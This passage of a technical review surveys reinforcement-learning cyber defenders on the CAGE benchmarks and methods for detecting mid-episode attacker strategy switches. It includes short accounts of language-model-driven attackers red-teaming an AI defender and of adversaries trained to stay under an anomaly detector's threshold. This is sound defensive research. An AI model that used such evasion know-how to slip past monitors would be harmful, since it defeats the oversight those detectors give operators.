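Changing the network did more harm than changing the attacker in this way. When the researchers swapped two enterprise servers and their operating systems, Multi-Ensemble lost 45.1 points in 100 steps against the ordinary Meander. Which decoys work depends on the operating system, so the ones Multi-Ensemble had learned to place on those servers probably no longer worked.

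### A slower attacker and a wrong identification

In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) tested two defenders, without retraining, against "sleepy" versions of B_line and Meander. These attackers do nothing on half their turns, chosen at random, and otherwise behave as before, so they should be easier to stop. One defender was CardiffUni's, which won CAGE-2. The other was the paper's own, which represents the network as a graph, with machines as nodes and communication between them as links. It had trained against B_line or Meander with equal probability in each episode.

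In the worst case, CardiffUni's defender lost about 20 times as many points to the sleepy version of an attacker as to the original version. The defender has one specialist for each attacker and a hand-written rule that selects between them. Against the sleepy Meander, the rule selected the B_line specialist. The graph-based defender lost about half as many points to the sleepy B_line as to the ordinary one, and roughly the same number or slightly fewer to the sleepy Meander than to the ordinary Meander.

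King and colleagues credit the graph representation for the difference. Their test doesn't isolate its effect, because their defender also has a single policy and so cannot pick the wrong specialist. An ordinary PPO policy trained against both attackers would have been the natural control. The version of their defender in this test also depends on reading the machines in a fixed order. When the researchers shuffled that order, its score fell to −1,950.72, about what random actions achieve.

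The slower attacker hurt CardiffUni's defender because the defender misidentified it. A mid-episode switch can cause the same failure by making a correct identification out of date. This happened in Potteiger and colleagues' RedSwitch test, where the defender that identified its attacker only once scored −32.03. The benefit of choosing the right specialist therefore has to be weighed against the harm of confidently choosing the wrong one.

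### Why some specialists transfer well

In some settings the choice of training attacker hardly matters. *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations* (Nyberg and Johnson, NDSS workshop, 2023) presents defenders for an attack graph, which is a map of the steps an intruder can take and which steps open up others. The attacker tries to capture certain steps, called "flags". The defender can enable defences that block particular steps, each with an ongoing penalty, and it receives alerts with a 10% rate of false and missed reports.

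The researchers used four attackers. One picks available steps at random. A breadth-first attacker takes every step at one depth before going deeper, while a depth-first attacker follows each branch to its end. The pathfinder knows the whole graph and takes the shortest route to each flag. They trained one PPO defender against each attacker and a fifth against a mixture of them, with one attacker drawn at the start of every episode. They then tested all five defenders against every attacker.

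The defender trained on the breadth-first attacker had the best score against its own attacker but did significantly worse than the other defenders against the other attackers. The remaining four defenders' average scores over all attackers did not differ significantly. The defender trained on the depth-first attacker was the weakest against its own attacker but much better against the rest. Nyberg and Johnson conclude that the policies can generalise across attackers and that some attackers make better training opponents than others. With only three random seeds per defender, though, the lack of significant differences is weak evidence that the four defenders perform equally well.

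Several features of this game make transfer easy. All four attackers target the same flags, so a defence placed directly in front of a flag works against any of them. If the attacker has already taken the step that a defence protects, enabling the defence clears that step, and the defence then stays on. Episodes last 9 steps on average, which leaves little time for small differences to build up. The researchers point out that a fixed rule of enabling a defence whenever an alert appears on a step below it would transfer perfectly, because it ignores the attacker's strategy. The closer a learned policy is to this rule, the less it should lose against a new attacker.

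Mistakes matter more in CAGE-2. The defender has to place decoys before the attacker arrives, so it benefits from predicting the attacker's next move, but the prediction can be wrong. This also explains why a defender can be skilled against one attacker and fragile against another. A specialist can prepare very precisely for B_line's fixed route, but that preparation is of little use against Meander.

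MiniCAGE shows a pattern similar to the breadth-first result. Meander is also a broad, slow attacker, and the defender trained against it loses more performance than the other specialist when the two swap attackers. Perhaps a defender that trains only on slow attackers learns that it can safely wait. Two experiments, one of them with overlapping uncertainty, are not enough to establish this, but varying only the attacker's speed would be an easy test.

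Training against more than one attacker can help a defender even against a familiar one. King and colleagues found that a graph-based defender trained only on Meander did slightly worse against Meander than one trained on both attackers. On MiniCAGE, however, the defender trained on a mix of attackers lost an average of 18 points more to Meander than the one trained only on Meander. Longer training may explain the difference, since the graph-based defenders trained for about ten million steps (100,000 episodes of 100 steps), while the MiniCAGE training curves stop at 2.5 million.

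### Attackers that plan and learn

The attackers described so far follow scripts. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration*, Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026) tested H-MARL Expert, which they describe as the strongest published defender for CAGE 4, against attackers driven by language models. CAGE 4 is a later challenge in the same series, in which five cooperating defenders protect a divided network over 500 steps.

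Language models acting alone failed to sustain an attack through its stages, and models specialised for security achieved only limited compromise. An attacker that combined a language model with reinforcement learning was effective. The models had between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters, so the failures of the models acting alone are weak evidence about larger ones. Results also depend on the setting. Shaikh and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation by Rigaki and colleagues in another simulator, where language models without special training matched or beat trained reinforcement-learning attackers in most scenarios.

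The combined attacker learned by practising against a fixed defender, so it is more like the adversary in Gleave and colleagues' robot games than like RedSwitch. It can also change its plan during an episode. However, the main findings compare kinds of attacker and do not isolate how much worse the defender does when an attacker changes its plan than when an equally capable attacker keeps the same one.

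### How far the benchmark scores can be trusted

All these conclusions rest on simulator scores. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the scores of two CAGE 4 defenders, H-MARL Expert and KEEP. KEEP is a graph-based defender from Cybermonic, where King and colleagues work. The audit's averages were close to the published ones. KEEP scored −191.34 in the audit against a published −193.68, and H-MARL Expert scored −131.34 against −129.53.

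Small differences between such averages mean little. KEEP draws each action at random from the probabilities its policy assigns, and the challenge's evaluation script fixes the random seed for the network but not for these draws. At the standard setting, the draws account for 88.9% of the variation between KEEP's episodes. Runs of the same policy on the same 100 network seeds differed by up to 14.9 points, while the top two entries on the leaderboard are 4.65 points apart.

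Results also vary when the same method is retrained. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP with three seeds, after repairing faults in its training code, and the results ranged from −316.72 to −189.97. A single trained policy may therefore perform unusually well or badly for its method. This affects many of the comparisons above, which often use one policy to represent a whole approach.

The score also combines damage from the attacker with penalties for defensive actions. CAGE 4 deducts one point for every Restore, and at the standard setting these deductions make up 41.4% of KEEP's loss. They also account for 40.3 of the 50.89 points that separate KEEP from H-MARL Expert in the auditors' own runs, so most of that gap reflects how often each defender orders a Restore. If an agent receives a Restore order while it is still carrying out its last order, the simulator silently discards the new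 one but still deducts the point. Both defenders normally check for this. When the auditors switched off H-MARL Expert's check, it lost another 145.98 points per episode, although the actions carried out on the network did not change.

The auditors limit their findings to CAGE 4, where orders are discarded because actions take several steps. Their general cautions also apply to CAGE-2, which likewise deducts a point for each Restore. *Beyond CAGE* also reported high variance between seeds. The 2.6-point drop for its Transfer Learning defender with action embedding is therefore too small to interpret with confidence. The differences of 43 and 60 points on MiniCAGE are harder to dismiss because they are large relative to their confidence intervals.

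In the audit, Rice and colleagues wrote a variant of the standard scripted attacker that has the same actions but chooses them with different probabilities, so it spends more time on disruption and returns more often to machines it already controls. Against this variant, KEEP's average loss rose from 187.32 to 1,115.65, and H-MARL Expert's rose from 136.43 to 842.76. Both losses grew about sixfold, which noise of around 15 points cannot explain.

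Any defender would have suffered much of the increase in loss, because the new attacker is designed to do more damage, but some of the increase was avoidable. The auditors added a scripted supervisor that had access to the true state of the network and could order Restores whenever an agent was free. It recovered about 67% of the extra loss for KEEP and 59% for H-MARL Expert. These shares do not measure how much loss came from unfamiliarity with the new attacker, because the supervisor had information that neither defender has. The audit also includes no defender trained against the new attacker.

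### Few of these tests change the attacker mid-episode

Most of these experiments change the attacker between training and testing, and the new attacker keeps its strategy for the whole episode. This is true of RandomMeander, the sleepy attackers, the attack-graph tests and the audit's variant, and almost certainly of the MiniCAGE mixture. The combined language-model attacker can change its plan within an episode, but RedSwitch is the clearest test of a sudden switch at a known step.

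Losses don't build up evenly over an episode, so a weighted average of a defender's scores against two attackers is not a reliable estimate of its score when one attacker becomes the other partway through. For example, if Meander became B_line at step 20 of a 100-step episode, adding a fifth of the MiniCAGE Meander specialist's score against Meander to four fifths of its score against B_line would give −75.4. The competition's results for a defender that does nothing, reproduced in *Beyond CAGE*, show how uneven the losses are.

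| Part of the episode | Points lost per step to B_line | Points lost per step to Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 30 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| Steps 31 to 50 | 13.1 | 11.4 |
| Steps 51 to 100 | 13.1 | 14.1 |

These rates come from the differences between average losses in episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps. Meander does little measurable damage in its first 30 steps, when RedSwitch changes strategy. The score at the switch may therefore be good even though the attacker already holds many machines. If one of those machines is on B_line's route, the attacker can skip part of B_line's slow opening, and the averaged estimate is too optimistic. If Meander has used its turns on machines that B_line doesn't need, B_line has to start almost from the beginning with fewer steps left, and the estimate is too pessimistic.

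## Detecting a switch from state transitions

A CAGE-2 defender cannot see the attacker's actions, so it can only detect a switch from its observations and its own past actions. The transition monitor that Samaddar and colleagues built for CAGE-2 uses only these.

### A record of normal transitions

Samaddar and colleagues started with a fully trained defender and an attacker that keeps to one strategy. They recorded a million transitions over 10,000 episodes for each of two attacker strategies, Meander and B_line. Each set took almost 27 hours to collect in the simulator.

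Each record then goes into a probabilistic neural network, which stores its training examples and compares new inputs with them. The network has a unit for each of the million stored transitions and an output for each distinct observation in the record. Given an observation and an action, it activates the units for transitions that began with exactly that pair. It then estimates the probability of each next observation as the share of those transitions that led to it. A table of counts would give the same estimates. Training takes about four minutes.

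At each step of an episode, the monitor looks up the previous observation and the defender's last action in the record. It accepts the new observation if the record lists it as a successor with a probability above the threshold ρ. Otherwise it raises an alarm.

The lookup requires an exact match, so an observation that differs from a recorded one in a single bit counts as new. This is workable in CAGE-2 because few of the possible observations occur. The record also depends on the defender's policy. If the defender takes an action that it never took in the same situation during recording, the list of successors is empty and the monitor raises an alarm regardless of what the attacker did. A defender with several policies therefore needs a separate record for each.

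### Why "never seen before" is the only usable threshold

To choose ρ, Samaddar and colleagues ran the monitor on 1,000 episodes against each attacker. None of these episodes contained a switch, so every alarm was false. The flagged episodes in the table are those with at least one alarm.

| Threshold ρ | Meander episodes flagged (of 1,000) | B_line episodes flagged (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
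| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All the later experiments used ρ = 0, where the paper's definition and its algorithm give different results. Under the definition, a transition is out-of-distribution if its probability is *below* ρ. No probability is below zero, so the monitor would never raise an alarm. The algorithm accepts a transition only if its probability is *above* ρ, so it rejects any transition with zero probability. The 15 and the 1 must therefore have come from the algorithm.

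With ρ = 0, the monitor checks only whether a transition occurs anywhere in the record, so it misses a switch that merely makes rare transitions common.

The record has a million entries, so a transition at or below the threshold of 0.00001 occurred at most ten times in it. The attacker has 100 chances per episode to cause a transition that rare. If these transitions are spread evenly, they need to make up only about 1.5% of all steps for 782 of 1,000 B_line episodes to contain one. For all 1,000 Meander episodes to contain one, the share has to be above roughly 5%, which is plausible because Meander moves at random.

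The jump from 15 flagged episodes to 1,000 is still surprisingly steep. If 1.5% of new episodes contain a transition missing from the record, then about 1.5% of the recorded episodes, or 150 out of 10,000, should contain a transition found in no other episode, because new and recorded episodes come from the same process. Transitions recorded once must therefore be scarce, while those recorded a few times must be common enough to appear in every Meander episode. In noisy data, transitions recorded once are usually the more common of the two. One possible explanation is that the test episodes shared random seeds with the recorded ones and so repeated many of their transitions. In that case, the false-alarm rate on truly new episodes would be higher than 1.5%. The paper does not report how its authors chose the seeds.

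Samaddar and colleagues also found that the median reward rose towards zero as they raised ρ. They attribute this to higher thresholds including more familiar transitions, on which the defender loses fewer points. If they are right, the defender loses more points on transitions missing from the record than on rare ones, which is another argument for ρ = 0.

### From flagged episodes to a rate per step

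A false-alarm rate per episode depends on how long the episodes are. To compare detectors across settings, it helps to convert it into a rate per step. If every step has the same independent chance q of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in an episode of H steps is

F = 1 − (1 − q)ᴴ

For Meander, F = 0.015 and H = 100, which gives q ≈ 0.00015, or one false alarm in about 6,600 steps. For B_line, the rate is about 0.00001. Both estimates are imprecise because so few episodes were flagged. With 15 flagged episodes, the Meander rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.00008 to 0.00025. B_line had only one, which is too few to conclude much more than that false alarms are rare.

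At a false-alarm rate of 0.00015 per step, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.5% in a 30-step episode and 7% in a 500-step episode, the length used in CAGE 4. A monitor that checked a continuously running network once per minute would raise a false alarm about every four and a half days.

The assumption of equal, independent chances is only approximate. Every CAGE-2 episode starts from the same clean network, so the record probably covers the opening steps much better than the later ones. Alarms may also cluster, because one unusual event can lead to a series of unusual states. The paper counts flagged episodes, not individual alarms, so 0.00015 is best read as the rate at which runs of false alarms begin.

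### Switching to a strategy the defender has never met

Samaddar and colleagues then tested the monitor on RedSwitch's change from Meander to B_line. In one experiment, the defender had a policy and a record for both strategies. The paper plots five randomly chosen episodes from this experiment, and in each one the monitor raised an alarm at the step right after the switch.

In the other experiment, the defender lacked the B_line policy, the B_line record and the part that chooses between strategies. It had only what it had learned against Meander, so B_line stood in for an unknown attacker. Over up to 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, the monitor again detected the switch promptly, according to the paper. It also flagged many more transitions per episode than when the defender knew B_line, because it kept comparing B_line's effects with a record of Meander's.

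The two experiments provide less independent evidence of detection than they seem to. In both, the attacker makes the same switch and the monitor uses the Meander record until the first alarm, so they differ only after that alarm. The larger number of flagged transitions still suggests a way to tell a switch from an isolated odd event. At a false-alarm rate of 0.00015 per step, the probability of a second, unrelated false alarm within 20 steps of the first is about 0.3%. A long run of alarms therefore points to a lasting change, although the probability is higher if false alarms cluster.

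The paper does not report the distribution of detection delays or how many switches the monitor missed, and a defender needs both. An alarm that usually comes one step after a switch but sometimes takes 20 would look prompt in most plots, yet the slow cases could account for most of the losses at the operational server.

It also tests only one pair of strategies, Meander and B_line, which are very different. Strategies that overlap heavily would be a harder test. Suppose Meander switched to a version of itself that made the same moves but targeted servers more often than user machines. Most of the resulting transitions would already be in the record, so the monitor might miss the switch for a long time. Such a switch could still be damaging, since Rice and colleagues' CAGE 4 attacker increased losses about sixfold by changing only the probabilities of its existing actions.

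Samaddar and colleagues conclude that the monitor can assure safety, but two scripted attackers in one simulator are too little evidence for that claim. They acknowledge that the same attacker may behave differently on a real network and that a real adversary could invent a new strategy during an attack.

### When no state ever repeats

In a robot simulator, states are real numbers such as positions and speeds, so no transition repeats exactly and a lookup table would flag every step. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) instead trained a model to predict the next state and raised an alarm when the actual state was too far from the prediction.

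Their detector, PEDM, consists of five neural networks, each trained on a different random resample of the record. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a mean and a variance for every number in the next state. The variance represents randomness in the environment, while differences between the networks show where there was too little data to predict reliably. The detector draws 200 guesses from each network and measures the distance from each of the 1,000 guesses to the state that followed. The anomaly score is the smallest distance. Haider and colleagues found that this worked better than the average distance, since one close guess is enough to show that the outcome was plausible.

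They tested PEDM on four simulated control tasks. In each episode they introduced a disturbance at a random step and kept it until the end, so the test has the same structure as a mid-episode switch. The disturbances included heavier body parts, altered actions and a constant push. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), here the probability that a random step after the change has a higher anomaly score than a random step before it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

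| Task | PEDM, minor disturbances | PEDM, severe disturbances | Nearest neighbours, severe disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Pusher | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Reacher | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

PEDM performed close to chance on minor disturbances, which were changes of about 1%. Haider and colleagues accept this because the controllers' rewards also changed by no more than 1%. They chose disturbances whose size roughly matched their effect on the reward, and they note that an environment can in theory change drastically without affecting the reward at all. An attacker quietly taking over user machines in CAGE-2 comes close to that case, because the reward barely falls until the attack reaches the servers.

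The nearest-neighbour method in the last column measures how far a new transition lies from the closest ones in the record, so it is the continuous counterpart of Samaddar and colleagues' lookup. It matches PEDM on HalfCheetah but does much worse on Cartpole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. The Cartpole controller lost only 2% of its reward even under the severe disturbances, so it stayed in familiar states and mainly the effects of its actions changed. A model that predicts the outcome of each action can detect that change. A network defender that contains a new attacker well might likewise see few unfamiliar observations after a switch, even though the defender's actions no longer have their usual effects.

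Haider and colleagues also tried using disagreement among the predictions as the score, without comparing the predictions to what happened. This did much worse, with AUCs of 0.48 to 0.74. They suspect that the five networks often make the same confident mistake in unfamiliar situations. A defender's model therefore may not show uncertainty when the attacker changes strategy.

AUC averages over all possible thresholds, but a working detector needs one. Haider and colleagues assumed that no examples of disturbances would be available for setting it, and compared two thresholds taken from five held-out normal episodes, the highest score and the mean score. The highest score worked better on three tasks. On HalfCheetah it did much worse, with an F1 score of 0.60 against 0.83 for the mean. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of disturbed steps caught. HalfCheetah's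 episodes last 1,000 steps and the others 150 or 200, so its five normal episodes contained more extreme scores, which made the threshold too high.

The "never seen before" rule has the same weakness. A longer record contains more of Meander's rare transitions, so the monitor raises fewer false alarms, but it also accepts more of what a different attacker might do.

PEDM assumes the agent can see the full state, so it would need changes to work in CAGE-2. There, different sets of compromised machines can produce the same observation, and the next observation may be unpredictable even if the attacker hasn't switched strategies.

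### Changed dynamics and unfamiliar states

A prediction-error detector can also miss states that are new to the defender. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) distinguishes a changed transition function from a state the agent encountered too rarely in training. It argues that Haider and colleagues' approach cannot identify an unfamiliar state as the cause of a problem. If the model happens to predict well in such a state, its error stays low, even though the policy may not have learned how to act there.

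A strategy switch can cause both problems. Samaddar and colleagues' monitor reacts to either, but its alarm does not show which one occurred.

The 2025 method learns the normal transitions with a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress data and reconstruct it. It sets the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which ranks a new score against scores from normal data that the model did not train on. If the new data come from the same process as those normal data, the chance of a false alarm stays below a level the user chooses. The guarantee does not cover how many real changes the detector will catch. Whether the chosen level applies to steps or to episodes also matters, because by the formula above, a 1% chance per step would produce a false alarm in 63% of 100-step episodes.

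### Changes that no single step reveals

All these methods judge one transition at a time. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) argues that this misses an important class of changes, and that earlier benchmarks did not reveal the problem. Those benchmarks mostly added noise that was independent from step to step, or made a fixed change such as stronger gravity, and a one-step detector can catch both. A smudged camera lens, by contrast, causes a series of related errors, each of which may be too small to notice. The paper also criticizes earlier detectors for basing each decision on the latest score alone.

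To test this, they built environments in which the noise kept the same strength throughout an episode and only the relationship between noise values changed, at a random step. Before that step the values were independent, and afterwards each one depended on the value one or two steps earlier. Each value still looked normal on its own, so the change was detectable only from the sequence.

Their own detector, DEXTER, analyses the last ten steps together. For each number in the state, it computes hundreds of statistics over this window, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between neighbouring values. It passes these statistics to an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random points. An unusual item tends to end up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high anomaly score. DEXTER averages the scores over all the numbers in the state.

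A second version, DEXTER+C, adds the scores up over time by a method called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"). If Aₜ is the anomaly score at step t and Ā is the average score in normal data, the running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

and the detector raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose the normal average is 0.40, τ is 0.5, and a change lifts the typical score to 0.45. No single score of 0.45 would stand out, but each one adds 0.05 to the total, which passes the threshold at the eleventh step. The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period before the change does not delay the alarm.

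Nasvytis and colleagues set τ so that 1% of normal episodes would cause a false alarm. For the 200-step episodes in most of their tests, that is about 0.00005 false alarms per step, a third of the Meander rate in CAGE-2. The actual rate may be higher than their target. In the published pseudocode, the total can fall below zero when the procedure sets τ, but not when the detector is running. The detector's totals are therefore at least as high as those used to set τ, and they cross it more often. The results tables list delays but no measured false-alarm rate, so they can't be used to check this.

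The next table shows some of the results. The delays are for the CUSUM versions of both detectors. A delay of about 200 means the detector almost never raised an alarm before the episode ended.

| Change | PEDM: AUC | PEDM: delay in steps | DEXTER: AUC | DEXTER: delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone becomes correlated (one step back) | 0.51 | 200 | 0.89 | 20 |
| Cartpole, strong observation noise becomes correlated (one step back) | 0.60 | 199 | 0.93 | 15 |
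| Cartpole, weak constant push | 0.59 | 127 | 0.72 | 48 |
| Cartpole, strong constant push | 1.00 | 1 | 0.56 | 200 |

PEDM catches a strong push almost at once but misses the changes in correlation, while DEXTER does the opposite. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both kinds of detector together. DEXTER also has trouble in larger environments. On Reacher, when the noise affected the underlying state, its AUC was between 0.51 and 0.70, and its average delay ranged from 61 to 199 steps.

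A switch from Meander to B_line is more like the strong push, since it quickly produces transitions that are absent from the record. A switch between overlapping strategies is more like the change in correlation, and the failed threshold of 0.00001 may be worth revisiting for that case. Samaddar and colleagues rejected it because nearly every normal episode contained at least one alarm, but a defender doesn't have to react to the first alarm. If rare transitions normally make up 7% of steps against Meander and a switch raises this to 25%, a running total of alarms would detect the increase, even though each alarm is weak evidence by itself. The paper doesn't test such a rule, which would also take time to detect a switch. DEXTER+C needed 8 to 15 steps in its best tests, which is a small part of a 200-step episode but between a quarter and a half of a 30-step one.

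*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025), a successor to DEXTER, replaces DEXTER's 794 statistics per window with two: the mean of the window and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones. Aljaafari and colleagues report about 600 times less computation and an average accuracy gain of about 5 percentage points over strong baselines, which suggests that most of DEXTER's statistics are unnecessary.

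This may not carry over to CAGE-2, where each part of the observation is a single bit. For a bit, the mean is the share of recent steps on which it was 1, and the similarity depends only on how many earlier values differ from the current one. Together, these statistics give the current value and the number of ones in the window, but not the order of the earlier values. They would not detect a new strategy that changed only that order.

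### When another agent's behaviour is the anomaly

Extra gravity and faulty sensors, unlike an attacker, don't choose actions. The closest tests in which the anomaly is another agent's behaviour involve cooperative teams. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) studies teams in which an adversary takes control of one member and the other members have to notice. The detector uses the suspect's actions, which a CAGE-2 defender cannot see, but the experiments still show how quickly a change in another agent's policy can become detectable, including when it happens mid-episode.

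After the team has finished training, each member trains a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, to predict what each teammate will do. From the member's own observations, the network assigns a probability p(a) to every action a that the teammate could take. When the teammate takes action aₜ, the member computes

zₜ = log( p(aₜ) / maxₐ p(a) )

The score is 0 if the teammate takes the most likely action and negative otherwise. If the three possible actions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, taking the least likely one gives −1.8. If all actions are equally likely, the score is 0 whatever the teammate does, so the step provides no evidence. The detector averages the scores over a window or the whole episode so far, and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold.

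Kazari and colleagues tested this in two StarCraft II battles, a game where predators chase prey, and one where agents collect food together. One attack directly controlled the victim's actions to minimise the team's reward, and another manipulated the victim's observations. The AUC for distinguishing whole episodes with an attack from those without was at least 0.96 for both attacks in the StarCraft and predator games. In the food game, it was 0.98 when the attack controlled actions and 0.87 when it manipulated observations.

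They also ran versions in which the attack began at a random step in the first half of the episode. In the larger StarCraft battle, where episodes last up to 150 steps, the detector needed fewer than 10 steps on average when the attack began at the start, and around 20 or fewer when it began later. Part of the extra delay comes from averaging over the whole episode. Suppose normal behaviour scores −0.2 per step, the attack scores −2, and the threshold is −0.6. An attack from the first step crosses the threshold immediately, but one that begins after 40 normal steps takes 12 steps to pull the average below it. A shorter window drops the normal steps sooner, but its average is noisier. To keep false alarms at 1% of episodes, the researchers had to set a stricter threshold for short windows, and detection became slower overall.

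Starting mid-episode made some attacks slower to detect, but a more cautious adversary, trained to do damage while keeping its scores close to normal, took less time to detect. Scores tend to be highest at the beginning of an episode, when the actions are hard to predict, so an adversary that starts then is somewhat harder to detect.

The cautious adversary usually had to do less damage to avoid detection. The exception was the food game, where the researchers trained an attack that did as much damage as the unrestricted one, and the detector caught it in only about 20% of episodes. They suggest that the agents' observations may have overlapped too little for one agent to judge another, or that the task needed such close cooperation that a small deviation was enough to ruin it.

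*Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) presents a later version that handles continuous actions, such as the force a motor applies. It predicts each teammate's action as a bell-shaped distribution over d dimensions. If the prediction is accurate, the same score has a mean of −d/2 and a variance of d/2 in every state. This constant baseline lets the detector use CUSUM, which prevents earlier normal steps from diluting the signal. The detector keeps one running total for scores that are too low and another for scores that are too high, so it can also catch an adversary that hides by behaving more predictably than a normal teammate.

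In all four test environments, this detector had an AUC of at least 0.99 against the most damaging attack. Kazari and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can escape it. In a communication game called World Comm, random actions by the victim reduced the team's reward from 37.6 to 30.4, about two thirds of the damage done by the worst attack, but the AUC was only 0.68. In Multiwalker, where robots carry a load together, small changes to the victim's actions did about a third of the worst attack's damage, with an AUC of 0.67.

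## Detecting a switch from the opponent's actions

An agent that can see its opponent's moves can test for a switch more directly than a CAGE-2 defender can. It can predict each move from the strategy it believes the opponent is using, and suspect a switch when the predictions start to fail. Researchers had used this test in repeated games and simulated markets before Kazari and colleagues applied it to teammates.

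### Learning a model and watching it fail

MDP-CL (CL stands for "continuous learning") is an early method, first tested on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agent first explores to learn how the opponent behaves, models this behavior as a Markov decision process, and computes the best policy for that model. While using that policy, it learns a second model from newer play. Every w rounds it compares the two models, and if they differ by more than a threshold, it discards the old one and starts learning again.

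The best values of w and the threshold depend on the game and the opponent, so they are hard to choose in advance. Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions*, proposed an alternative called DriftER, which keeps one model and monitors its error rate. At each step, DriftER computes a 95% confidence interval for that rate and checks whether the upper limit has risen. If 4 of the first 40 predictions were wrong, the upper limit is 23.1%. Another wrong prediction raises it to 25.5%, and a correct one lowers it to 22.5%. DriftER infers a switch when the limit has risen on at least m of the last n steps.

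One experiment compared MDP-CL and DriftER in PowerTAC, a simulated energy market. The opponent bid a fixed price of 20 for electricity during the first 100 timeslots and 34 after that. The learner could bid 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35, so three of its prices beat the opponent before the switch and only one did afterwards. Over ten runs, MDP-CL took an average of 85.0 timeslots to detect the switch and DriftER took 33.2. MDP-CL compared its models only every 25 timeslots, so it must often have missed the change at the first few comparisons.

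DriftER detected switches faster than MDP-CL but didn't earn more. Its average profit was 253.0 and MDP-CL's was 261.3, a small difference given how much the results varied between runs. The opponent, however, earned less against DriftER (228.7) than against MDP-CL (253.5), and the gap was larger when the opponent's bids were noisy (229.0 and 305.6). The opponent's profit matters to a network defender, whose purpose is to limit what the attacker gains.

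A later version of DriftER requires the upper limit to rise on every one of the last n steps. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents*, prove a result about how large n should be. Assume that an opponent that hasn't switched departs from its strategy with probability at most ε per step. If the model is otherwise accurate, n wrong predictions in a row have a probability of at most εⁿ, and setting this equal to a small number δ gives

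n = log δ / log ε

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, n is 3. The paper describes the result as a guarantee of detecting switches with probability 1 − δ, but the theorem assumes that the limit has already risen n times. It therefore bounds the chance of a false alarm, but not how long after a switch those rises will come. If the old model is wrong about the new strategy on half of all steps, three errors in a row take 14 steps on average, and if it is wrong on 30% of steps, they take about 51. The false-alarm bound also covers only one particular run of three steps. Over 100 steps, an opponent that makes random mistakes 10% of the time has about an 8% chance of causing a false alarm.

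### The need for a stationary period

Both methods assume the opponent keeps to one strategy while they learn it. If the opponent switches during that time, the learned model mixes two strategies and may predict neither well. In the PowerTAC test, DriftER's learning phase lasted 25 timeslots, and after an alarm it needed another 25 to learn the new strategy. RedSwitch can switch as early as step 10, and some CAGE-2 episodes last only 30 steps. A network defender would also have to explore while learning, which means trying poor responses during an attack.

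DiGiovanni (2021) warns that an opponent that switches policies may also exploit the learning phase by trying to "teach" the learner mistaken beliefs about the opponent's future behaviour. If the learner fails to adapt, its shortfall relative to the best policy can grow in proportion to the length of the game.

Even with a good model, an agent can miss a switch if its own policy keeps it out of the situations where the two strategies differ. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call this "shadowing". For example, a CAGE-2 defender that always cleans user machines promptly might never learn how the attacker behaves once it reaches a server. DriftER counters shadowing with "drift exploration", in which the agent sometimes takes an action other than the one it rates highest, even after it has finished learning. In *An exploration strategy facing non-stationary agents*, Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues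 (2017) built this into R-MAX#, a learning algorithm that collects what reward it can in the short term but eventually explores again to look for changes. They prove that it will detect a switch after a finite amount of experience. For a network defender, exploring could mean leaving an infected machine alone to see what the attacker does, which may be more dangerous than the switch itself.

A defender trained in a simulator can shorten the learning phase by storing models of likely attacker strategies in advance. It then only has to detect when its current model no longer fits the attacker's actions.

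### From a running error to OPS-DeMo

*Learning Against Non-Stationary Agents with Opponent Modeling & Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett and Roberts, 2018) combines an opponent model with deep reinforcement learning in the Switching Agent Model (SAM). SAM handles both gradual changes, as other agents learn, and sudden ones. It keeps a running error that grows when the opponent's actions depart from the assumed strategy, and subtracts a decay term so that ordinary prediction errors don't accumulate forever. If the running error passes a threshold, SAM infers that the opponent has switched strategy.

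*Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) points out that SAM did not specify how to calculate the decay or choose the next response, and that it was designed for opponents whose actions are deterministic. The paper's algorithm, OPS-DeMo (Online Policy Switch-Detection Model), specifies both and handles opponents that choose actions at random. It begins with a policy library that pairs each known opponent strategy with a PPO specialist trained against it.

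Suppose the assumed strategy chooses action a with probability p(a). When the opponent takes that action, the observed error is

e = 1 − p(a)

This is the total variation distance between the strategy's probabilities and a distribution that puts everything on the action the opponent took. An opponent that follows a random strategy still produces some error. Its average is

e_f = Σₐ p(a) [1 − p(a)]

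To represent an opponent that has left the strategy, Mridul and colleagues assume that it chooses uniformly among its n actions. The average error is then

e_nf = (n − 1) / n

whatever the assumed strategy was. The decay lies between these two averages:

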